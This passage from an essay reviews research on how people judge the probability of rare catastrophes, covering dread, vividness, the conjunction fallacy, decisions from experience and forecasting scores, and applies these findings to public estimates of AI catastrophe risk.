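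These answers still contain a disagreement about probability. People who expected a serious accident within their lifetime thought one was much more likely than the nuclear industry did. Availability might explain their belief, since nuclear accidents got a lot of press and reminded people of nuclear weapons. But the official estimates were unreliable too. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but couldn't say by how much. Slovic and colleagues declined to say which side was closer to the truth. They wrote that a vivid picture of a meltdown can inflate the public's fears, and that experts can fail to think of some of the ways a reactor might go wrong.

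Both sides can cite the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It was serious and did enormous damage to the American nuclear industry, but it killed nobody immediately, which is a problem for anyone who measures a disaster by its deaths. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein discuss a common proposal for setting safety budgets, which treats the social cost of an accident with *N* deaths as proportional to *N* raised to a power *a*. If *a* is above 1, one accident with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 accidents with one death each, which is the attitude of the doctor in the dam example. But whatever the value of *a*, the formula assigns no cost to an accident without deaths.

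They suggested that an accident matters partly because of what people learn from it. People may learn almost nothing new about trains from a crash that kills many passengers, while a small reactor failure suggests that the people in charge don't understand the machine. Someone who becomes more worried for that reason is revising a probability based on evidence, which can be sensible even if the accident hurt nobody.

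The nuclear surveys also had a narrow sample. Most of the data came from people at the University of Oregon and the League of Women Voters in Eugene, according to the abstract of *Images of disaster*, another article on the same surveys. The general public might have ranked nuclear power quite differently than these groups did, since the Active Club put it eighth.

### How much dread explains

Supporters of the method said that the factors explained most of the variation in perceived risk, often 60% or more. Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics and a persistent critic of the method, replied in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) that the true figure was about 20%, and that the higher one came from averaging people's answers before analyzing them.

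A made-up example shows how both figures can be correct. Suppose that individual ratings of a set of hazards have a total variance of 5, of which 1 comes from how much dread each hazard inspires, 0.25 from other features of the hazards that everybody reacts to alike, and 3.75 from differences between people and careless answers. Dread then explains 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings. If the same ratings are averaged across 75 people for each hazard, that last part shrinks to 3.75 ÷ 75, or 0.05, and dread explains 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, of the variance in the averages.

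Average risk ratings are fine for predicting which technologies will run into public opposition, but they are a poor guide to any one person's views. Researchers can ask why people rate nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, or why one person rates nuclear power as riskier than another does. Most studies that stopped averaging also switched from the first question to the second, so it was unclear which change had weakened the results. Researchers in Santiago, Chile, separated the two changes in *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007), and found that each reduced the explanatory power of the classic psychometric factors by a similar amount. However, according to *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), these factors explain individuals' ratings better than researchers had thought.

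The claim that Hollywood films make AI seem more dangerous than equally dangerous but duller technologies is about differences between hazards, which the method handles fairly well. The evidence is weaker for claims about differences between people, such as the claim that a particular forecaster gives a high estimate because of dread.

Sjöberg also doubted that dread causes perceived risk. A person who has concluded that reactors are likely to explode will naturally dread them. The surveys measured dread and perceived risk at the same time, so a correlation between them could arise either because fear distorted judgment or because judgment produced fear.

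Sjöberg also objected to the expert results. The original "experts" were a very small group of risk assessors who rated everything from food coloring to police work, and he didn't believe anyone could be an expert on all of it. When he and others surveyed specialists on particular hazards, the ratings had much the same structure as the public's but differed in level, mainly for risks in the specialists' own area of responsibility. Nuclear engineers thought nuclear power much less risky than the public did, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same. Food specialists showed a similar pattern. Specialists may know more about their own field, or they may be reluctant to think badly of what they manage. Either way, the nuclear engineers' ratings don't fit Wiener's suggestion that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes.

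The map also depends on the method. The results of factor analysis depend on which scales the researchers choose. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky instead asked people which hazards were similar, they got a different arrangement. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its scores on the usual scales were very different from theirs. Slovic and colleagues accepted that there was "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

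### AI on the scales

Slovic's group hoped to use the method to predict reactions to technologies that the public had barely noticed. In the 1980s they pointed to genetic engineering, which shared several of nuclear power's worst ratings. AI would be an obvious candidate now, since people could easily see it as new, hard to understand and outside their control. But people don't always rate computer technologies this way. In 1999, Sjöberg and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about information technology. Respondents had a very positive attitude to computers and thought that the risks fell mainly on others, as people usually do with smoking or drinking. People rate the danger from nuclear power as about the same for themselves and others.

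More recent surveys have adapted the method to AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave 1,100 people in Germany 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause. Participants rated each one for how likely, risky and useful it was, and how good or bad overall. They considered many of the developments likely and risky and saw limited use in them. Ratings of risk and usefulness together explained about 96% of the variance in the overall ratings. As with Slovic's figure, this percentage is high in large part because of averaging.

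In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), the same team compared the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought the developments were more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more useful. The likelihood question was about whether a development would happen at all, not whether it would do harm, so an expert who is sure that AI will take over much of medical diagnosis, and is pleased about it, would answer this way.

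The German surveys are therefore at best indirect evidence on whether people who dread AI also give a higher probability of catastrophe. The nuclear surveys suggest that dread and a higher probability can go together, since opponents both feared and expected an accident. However, Sjöberg found that once people think an accident is possible at all, its severity matters much more to their attitudes than its likelihood. Some opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s said they objected to the risk however small it was. If people feel the same way about AI, they could dread it intensely while giving catastrophe a tiny probability.

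### Driving instead of flying

The best-known evidence that dread changes what people do, and not only what they say in surveys, comes from the months after September 11, 2001, when many Americans stopped flying. Anyone who drove the same distance instead took on a much larger risk.

Gerd Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) estimated how many extra road deaths resulted from Americans avoiding flying after the attacks. In the last three months of 2001, about 350 more people died on American roads than the average for the same months in the previous five years. That was more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. His *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) extended the comparison to a full year. Traffic on interstate highways had risen, fatal crashes were above the earlier baseline in every month, and the estimate of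 extra deaths grew to about 1,500.

The weak point in this method is the baseline. Road deaths vary from year to year for many reasons, so an excess over the average doesn't show what caused it. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for long-term trends, weather and road conditions, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, roughly three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period. Their estimate of the total was as high as 2,300. Both studies support the claim that more people died on the roads, but their estimates differ so much that the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

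Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) questioned Gigerenzer's explanation in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*. They found that the extra deaths were concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, without a matching rise in the distance people drove. They suggested that people there were driving badly because they were upset, and pointed to a rise in drivers caught under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) responded with a state-by-state analysis, *9/11, Act II*. They found that deaths rose most where driving rose most, and that driving rose most in states with plenty of highways and cars. Distance from New York also mattered, but less. On balance, this favors Gigerenzer's account for the country as a whole, though stress may well have contributed.

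The effect did not recur in Spain. Alejandro López-Rousseau reported that after the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for a while but did not drive more, and fatal accidents did not increase. Fear of a dread risk causes additional deaths only if people switch to a more dangerous alternative.

Traffic statistics don't show whether people who drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks overestimated the chance of another hijacking. Sivak and Flannagan (2003) calculated in *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* that an attack on that scale would have had to happen about once a month for flying to be as dangerous as driving. Some people may have expected something close to that in October 2001, when nobody knew how many more attackers there were. Others may have thought another attack unlikely but still found it unbearable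 to sit in a plane, and others may have given up flying because of the new queues at airports.

### Insurance that people don't buy

Dread doesn't always lead people to give catastrophes too much weight. Insurers have trouble selling policies against floods and earthquakes. The US government subsidized flood insurance heavily to persuade homeowners in flood-prone areas to buy it, but few did, so it eventually made insurance a condition of federal money for building there. Most of the uninsured homeowners interviewed expected no federal aid after a disaster, and most seemed never to have thought about how they would recover.

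Slovic and colleagues reported similar results from laboratory experiments. People preferred to insure against small, fairly likely losses and tended to turn down insurance against large, unlikely ones. Economists would expect the reverse, because insurance is most useful against rare, ruinous losses. Participants seemed to regard a policy as an investment that ought to pay something back now and then. They also said they didn't want to worry about improbable things. The researchers had some sympathy with this, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and anyone who worried about every remote danger would never get anything done.

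Agar and Vilaça use much the same idea to argue that dramatic dangers crowd out mundane ones, but here the neglected danger is the dramatic one. Homeowners ignore the danger of a flood that destroys a town, even though it is easy to picture and can kill many people at once. Slovic's group noted that people living below great dams generally show little concern about experts' warnings.

Purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade, according to older research that Slovic and colleagues cite. The jump could be sensible, since people may learn from an earthquake that their area is more dangerous than they thought. The decline is harder to justify, because what they learned is still true five years later. It suggests that their decisions depend on how easily the danger comes to mind.

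But this still doesn't reveal which probability they had in their heads. Take a house that would lose $100,000 in a flood, with a 1% chance of one each year and a subsidized premium of $500. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so the policy is a bargain. An owner who declines it might think the chance is below 0.5%. Another might accept the 1% and treat anything that small as zero. A third might expect the insurer to find an excuse not to pay. In general, a person buys protection if

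*w*(*p*) × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability they believe in, *w*(*p*) is the decision weight they give it, *L* is the loss as they feel it and *C* is the cost. The purchase shows only whether the product on the left is bigger than the cost. A low probability, a low weight and a small loss all have the same effect on it.

People respond differently to the same risk when it is described over a longer period, which is some evidence that the weight they give to probabilities is part of the problem. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, chance of happening at least once in 25 years. In the experiments, people found protection more attractive over the longer period. In the 1980s, fewer than 20% of American motorists wore seat belts, and a fatal accident happened only about once in 3.5 million trips. Over 50 years of driving, the chance of being killed is about 1%,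 and people who considered this lifetime figure were also more favorable to seat belts than people who thought about one trip at a time. The long-run figure follows from the short-run one, so a person who gave every probability its proper weight would have no reason to respond differently.

### When the probability is printed on the page

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a possible outcome provokes strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is, and therefore respond strongly even to remote dangers. This claim is about how much weight people give to a probability, not how accurately they estimate it, so a researcher can test it by telling them the probability.

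Sunstein asked law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read that the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 and others that it was 1 in 100,000. Some read a plain description of the cancer and others a gruesome one that dwelt on the pain. With the plain description, the average offer was about $70 at the lower risk and about $190 at the higher one. With the gruesome description, it was about $130 and about $240. The gruesome description therefore raised offers at both risk levels, while a tenfold increase in risk raised them less than threefold.

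The emotional wording nearly doubled the average offer at the lower risk but added only about a quarter at the higher risk. The students also responded weakly to the probability when the description was plain, so strong emotion can't fully explain the weak response. They may have had trouble telling two tiny probabilities apart. The offers were also hypothetical, and law students are an unusual group.

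Probability neglect is compatible with people's failure to insure homes on flood plains, because in both cases people don't weigh a small probability by its size. They act as though an unlikely outcome might well happen if it frightens them, and as though it won't happen if it doesn't. Their response probably depends on whether something has recently reminded them of the danger and how that reminder made them feel.

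Neither indifference to AI catastrophe nor a demand for urgent action is a good guide to how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who never thinks about the danger may give a pollster as high a probability as a committed campaigner would, just as a homeowner without insurance may know that the river floods.

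## Experiments on vivid scenarios and on learning from experience

Surveys and sales records can't isolate the effect of vividness, because dangers that are easy to picture also tend to differ from others in how many people they kill at once and how much control people have over them. Experiments can hold these factors constant. Researchers write two versions of a message, give each to a randomly chosen group and compare the groups' judgments. The vivid version might use photographs, a personal story or shocking words, and the pallid one diagrams, statistics or abstract terms.

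Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and judged the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all," though many psychologists had expected a large one. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. At 0.31, the average person who got the vivid message agreed with it more than about 62% of those who got the pallid one, where 50% would mean no effect. Without the outlying studies, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22, or about 57% and 59%.

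The true effects could be smaller still. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a null result without giving the means. The results of the remaining small studies also tended to fall on one side of the average, which can happen when researchers don't publish null results. A test for this asymmetry came close to significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). Blondé and Girandola concluded that publication bias was unlikely, which seems too confident.

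The experiments also measured attitudes and intentions, typically toward a product or a health behavior, rather than probability estimates. Most participants were students. A photograph of a diseased lung can make a smoker like cigarettes less without changing the smoker's estimate of the chance of cancer. Vividness also changed attitudes less when the topic was negative, and catastrophe is a very negative topic.

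Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, tried to explain why vividness sometimes makes a message more persuasive, sometimes less, and often has no effect. They proposed that vivid details bring more related thoughts to mind, and that the effect on judgment depends on whether those thoughts support the message or count against it. On that account, a film about killer robots could make AI seem more dangerous to one viewer and make the worry seem sillier to another.

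*Beyond the Obvious* treats it as established that vivid information carries disproportionate weight, citing several experiments from the 1970s and 1980s. But Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a pallid one, though it had changed their attitudes no more. So people's sense that vivid messages are persuasive is weak evidence that they are. Critics who think Hollywood has inflated other people's estimates of AI risk may be relying on the same intuition.

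### A flood, and an earthquake that causes a flood

People can't judge the probability of a nuclear war between superpowers by recalling past cases, as they can with lung cancer. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, suggested that people judge such events by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems probable if they think of many stories, or a single compelling one, and impossible or nearly so if they think of none. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that one compelling story makes it harder to think of others. They expected many readers to remember feeling that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film about one, but they didn't test this.

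In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested how a story affects probability estimates by asking 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia about events that might happen in 1983. The students answered on a scale from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more." Some judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2%. Others judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 3.1%.

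These estimates can't both be right. California is in North America, so every year with a deadly Californian earthquake flood is also a year with a deadly North American flood. If the earthquake flood had a 3.1% chance of happening in 1983, a deadly flood of any kind in North America had at least that chance, and probably a higher one, since hurricanes and ordinary rain cause floods too. The probability of *A* and *B* together can never exceed the probability of *B* alone, and psychologists call the mistake of thinking it does the *conjunction fallacy*.

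Professionals did no better. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension at 0.47%. Estimates for a 30% fall in American oil consumption were also higher when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices to the scenario (0.36% against 0.22%).

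These forecasters were arguably reasonable. Each saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Someone who hadn't thought about Poland learned from the detailed question that there was a plausible way for relations to collapse, and it made sense to raise the estimate. On this reading, the bare question produced estimates that were too low because forecasters hadn't thought of Poland, and the detailed question didn't inflate the estimates.

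The experiment doesn't establish which reading is right, because it shows only that the two averages are inconsistent. For the flood, overestimation looks like the bigger problem, since no earthquake in California's recorded history has caused a flood on that scale, and a 3.1% annual chance would mean one about every thirty years. There is no comparable record for the diplomatic question.

Tversky and Kahneman found stronger evidence of a real fallacy in experiments where each person saw both options. In the most famous one, students read a description of Linda, a 31-year-old woman who sounds like a political activist, and chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second option. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still rated the second option as more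 probable. Doctors who ranked a patient's likely symptoms made the equivalent mistake in 91% of cases.

The detail about feminism misled people because it fitted Linda's description. A detail can also mislead people by seeming to explain the outcome. In another problem, students compared the statement that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack with the statement that he had had one and was over 55. The second seemed more probable to 58% of them. When the age referred to a different man in the survey, the figure dropped to 29%, although the probabilities were much the same. A motive can have the same effect. Students thought it more likely that a smuggler under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee, with no motive given. Stories about AI takeover typically include both a cause and a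 motive, so they ought to mislead people in the same way.

In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies this to futurists and invites readers to count the details in their favorite futurist's predictions. The warning holds equally for detailed stories of doom and of progress.

But Tversky and Kahneman also saw that judging by stories can make a disaster seem less likely than it is. A project with ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, fails 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Success still makes the better story, because every step in it is likely, while each way of failing is unlikely. Someone who imagines AI catastrophe as a particular plot with many turns will probably overestimate its probability, but may underestimate it when imagining the failure of a careful plan to keep AI safe, because no single way for the plan to fail seems likely.

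### Listing the ways something can happen

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned these results into a general account of judged probability. People don't attach probabilities to events, on this account, but to descriptions of events. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. If *A* and *B* describe two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the judged probability of *A* is

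*s*(*A*) ÷ (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

where *s* stands for support. The important assumption is that a description that lists specific possibilities usually gets more support than a description that covers the same possibilities without naming them.

Suppose that, to someone living below a dam, "the dam will fail this year" has a support of 2 and "the dam will hold" has a support of 98. The judged probability of failure is 2%. The question is then reworded as "an earthquake, record rain, a blocked spillway or something else will make the dam fail this year," which describes the same event. If each of the four parts gets a support of 1, the total is 4 and the judged probability rises to 4 ÷ 102, or 3.9%. Listing ways the dam could hold (the inspectors find the crack, the rain stops early, the engineers open the gates in time) can lower the estimate. If the list raises the support for holding from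 98 to 150, the judged probability of failure falls from 2% to 2 ÷ 152, or 1.3%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They described a young woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above." The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other conditions. Both groups knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%. With the short list, "none of the above" got 50% on average. With the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69%, although they covered the same possibilities, and gastroenteritis got 16% instead of 31%.

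In a second study, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged one of four possible outcomes:

- dying in hospital (14% on average)
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26%)
- living for between one and ten years (55%)
- living for more than ten years (69%)

The doctors' probabilities for the four outcomes added up to 164%, though they should have totaled 100% because one of the four has to happen. Each doctor had compared one specific outcome with an unspecified "anything else." An analyst who adds up separate probabilities for several kinds of AI disaster should expect the total to be too high as well.

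Redelmeier and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that people exaggerate the chance of whatever they are asked about. They asked medical students about only two outcomes. Some students put a patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and others put his chance of dying there at 21%. These add up to 99%, so asking about an outcome didn't inflate its estimate.

Longer lists don't necessarily make estimates less accurate. Appendicitis is an obvious explanation for pain in the lower right abdomen, and doctors with the short list may have forgotten to allow for it, in which case the longer list corrected a mistake. In the heart attack study, however, all four groups of doctors overestimated the frequency of the outcome they were judging, compared with published survival figures. Tversky and Koehler also found that people overestimate less when they judge how often something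 happens than when they judge how probable it is.

Engineers make lists like this when they draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel, the ignition and "all other problems." If somebody deletes the fuel and ignition branches, their share of the failures ought to move into "all other problems." Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people were quite insensitive to what was left out of a tree. People also thought a branch was more important when it was split into two. But adding detail to a whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, so detail doesn't always inflate an estimate by much.

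The result on omission is more worrying for anyone estimating the probability of a new kind of catastrophe. Nobody has a complete list of the ways advanced AI could go wrong, or of the safeguards against them, and a person looking at an incomplete list is unlikely to notice how much is missing.

### Dangers that are hard to imagine

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people imagined winning a contest or being arrested, and then believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe to it later. The usual explanation was availability. But if people judge an event's probability by how easy it is to imagine, trying to imagine a difficult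 one should make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues tested this with a disease, and found that imagining it raised people's perceived risk of catching it when it was easy to imagine and lowered it when it was difficult.

Asking people to picture a danger won't necessarily alarm them. Someone who tries and fails to picture how a computer program could kill eight billion people may become more confident that it won't happen, although the failure partly reflects the limits of their imagination and is only weak evidence about what programs can do.

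Detail and difficulty can therefore push the same person's estimates in opposite directions. A person may put the chance of any AI catastrophe too low because no route to it comes to mind. Reading a detailed story about AI takeover could correct that estimate while also leading the person to put the chance of that particular story too high. Whether the story has made the person more accurate depends on which of the two estimates a researcher asks for.

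Imagination can also help people judge risks when it is combined with facts. The MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 experiment in which Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues improved people's perception of pandemic risks by pairing facts with imagined consequences. They could compare those perceptions with real infection rates, but no such data exist for AI catastrophe.

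### Reading the odds and sampling them

All of these experiments describe a danger to people in words. But people also learn about danger from experience. Parents who look up the side effects of a common childhood vaccine will read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor knows the figure too, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure. So they may disagree about the vaccine despite accepting the same figure.

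Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two ways of learning. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it. They could click for free as often as they liked before choosing one button to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems below, in which each point was worth two cents. The last two columns give the share of students who chose the option in the first column.

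| Option with the better average payoff | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
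| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing (20%) | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

The third problem is the most like a catastrophe. Most students who read that there was a 10% chance of losing 32 points accepted a sure loss of 3 points to avoid it, but most students who sampled the gamble took the risk. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, and in every problem the students who sampled acted as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to those who read about it. The choices of the students who read the odds fit *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, in which people who read the odds give small probabilities too much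 decision weight. People who sample seem to give them too little.

Much of the explanation is that people take few samples. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Of the 25 students who sampled the 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw a 32. Across all problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Their choices followed what they had seen. When the rare outcome was bad and had turned up less often than expected, students chose the gamble that contained it 92% of the time, but only 50% when it had turned up at least as often as expected. Hertwig and colleagues also thought students gave the latest draws too much weight.

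Small samples become more skewed as the event gets rarer. Suppose 100 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster. About 82 of them will never see the disaster, so their observed rate is zero, which is too low. The other 18 will see it at least once, so their observed rate is 5% or more, which is far too high. The average over all 100 people is still correct. The residents below the dam, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, have a 95% chance of living there for fifty years without seeing it fail.

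This may be part of why homeowners on flood plains don't buy insurance, and why people living on the slopes of Vesuvius have been hard to move, even when the regional authorities offered considerable incentives.

Small samples can't be the whole explanation. In later experiments, the gap between reading the odds and sampling outcomes persisted even when people drew every outcome in the set, so that what they had seen matched the true odds exactly. Experience also changes people's choices quickly. When they choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to start with the certain loss and switch to the gamble in fewer than five rounds. In one set of experiments, people overestimated the probability of a rare event when asked but gave it too little weight in their choices, so a person can overestimate the risk of a disaster and still act as if it won't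 happen.

Nobody can sample an AI catastrophe, so the pattern carries over only by analogy. Someone who reads that researchers put the chance of extinction at a few percent is like the students who read the odds. Someone who has used AI systems every day for three years has, in effect, drawn about a thousand times without seeing a disaster. That experience may be reassuring, but it comes from past and present systems, and the forecasts are mostly about more capable ones. Also, the rarest outcome in the study had a probability of 2.5%, and people may not treat a one-in-a-million chance the same way.

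### A talk about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how a Harvard audience estimated the risk of AI catastrophe before and after a March 2026 event. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He gave a talk of about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. Soares therefore co-wrote a paper that measured his own persuasiveness.

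Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. They picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as the midpoints, 50% and 70%.

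That makes the shift look larger than it was. The mean rose about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. With ranges this wide, a median near a boundary can jump 20 points when a few people cross it.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | Participants | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
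| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the topic before. The result in the expert row comes from two people changing their minds, so it is very weak evidence.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and they were already more worried than other groups. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the probability of a similar outcome at 5%, although that question didn't ask people to assume unimpeded development. The people who didn't fill in the second form may have been less impressed than those who did, and those who did may have felt some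 pressure to agree with the speaker, even on an anonymous form.

The survey can't show whether vivid talk of extinction inflates estimates or whether people take the danger more seriously once they understand the arguments, because everybody heard the same event. The audience got reasons, examples, a frightening book title, an hour of thinking about extinction and the sight of a well-informed person who plainly believed it, all at the same time. Newcomers' estimates moved most, but both the arguments and the images would have been new to them. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but a gripping story could make people more confident too.

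Separating the two would take an experiment like the ones on vividness. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the argument in plain language, the same argument with a detailed story of how the machines win, the story on its own, or something unrelated of the same length. If the plain argument changed people's views as much as the argument with the story, vividness would have added nothing. If the story on its own changed their views just as much, there would be good reason to suspect that the arguments had little effect.

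## Forecasters' records on rare events that have resolved

Most participants in these experiments never found out whether their estimates were right, but forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms check forecasts against outcomes. A few thousand of their questions have resolved, enough to judge how forecasters do on events with a probability of 20% or 30%. They provide much less evidence about events as unlikely as most catastrophes, largely because few such events would be expected to occur in a sample that size.

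### Scoring a forecast of 1%

Organizers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. Their forecasts differ by a factor of ten, but their scores differ by only about 0.0001, far too little to affect a ranking.

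The scores differ noticeably only when events happen, and seeing even one rare event takes many questions. If each event has a true chance of 1%, the chance that at least one happens in *n* independent questions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 questions. For events with a true chance of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.

Even then, one event may not be enough to identify the better forecaster. Suppose the true chance is 1% on each of 300 questions, and one forecaster gave 1% every time while the other gave 0.1%. If exactly one event happens, the accurate forecaster's squared errors add up to 1.010 and the other's to 0.998, so the forecaster who was ten times too low wins. That forecaster also wins if no events happen, and the chance of at most one event is about 20%. Real sets of questions are also effectively smaller than they look, because questions about the same war or pandemic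 resolve together.

Some organizers use a logarithmic score instead. The penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

| Forecast | Squared error, no event | Squared error, event | Log penalty, no event | Log penalty, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
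| 1 in a million | almost 0 | 1.000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

When a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores hardly worse under squared error than one who gave it 1%, but their log penalty is three times as large. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, therefore recommends log scoring to anyone who wants forecasters not to miss cataclysms. But a disaster that didn't happen provides little information about forecasters' accuracy under any scoring rule. The log penalties for 1% and 0.1% then differ by only 0.009.

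### Three years of geopolitical questions

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments between university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the top 2% "superforecasters".

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of these volunteers made on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. On average, forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely a 65.4% chance, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by 2.1 percentage points, although the abstract puts the figure at 3%. Among people who worked in teams and had an hour's training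 in probability, overconfidence was 0.7 points.

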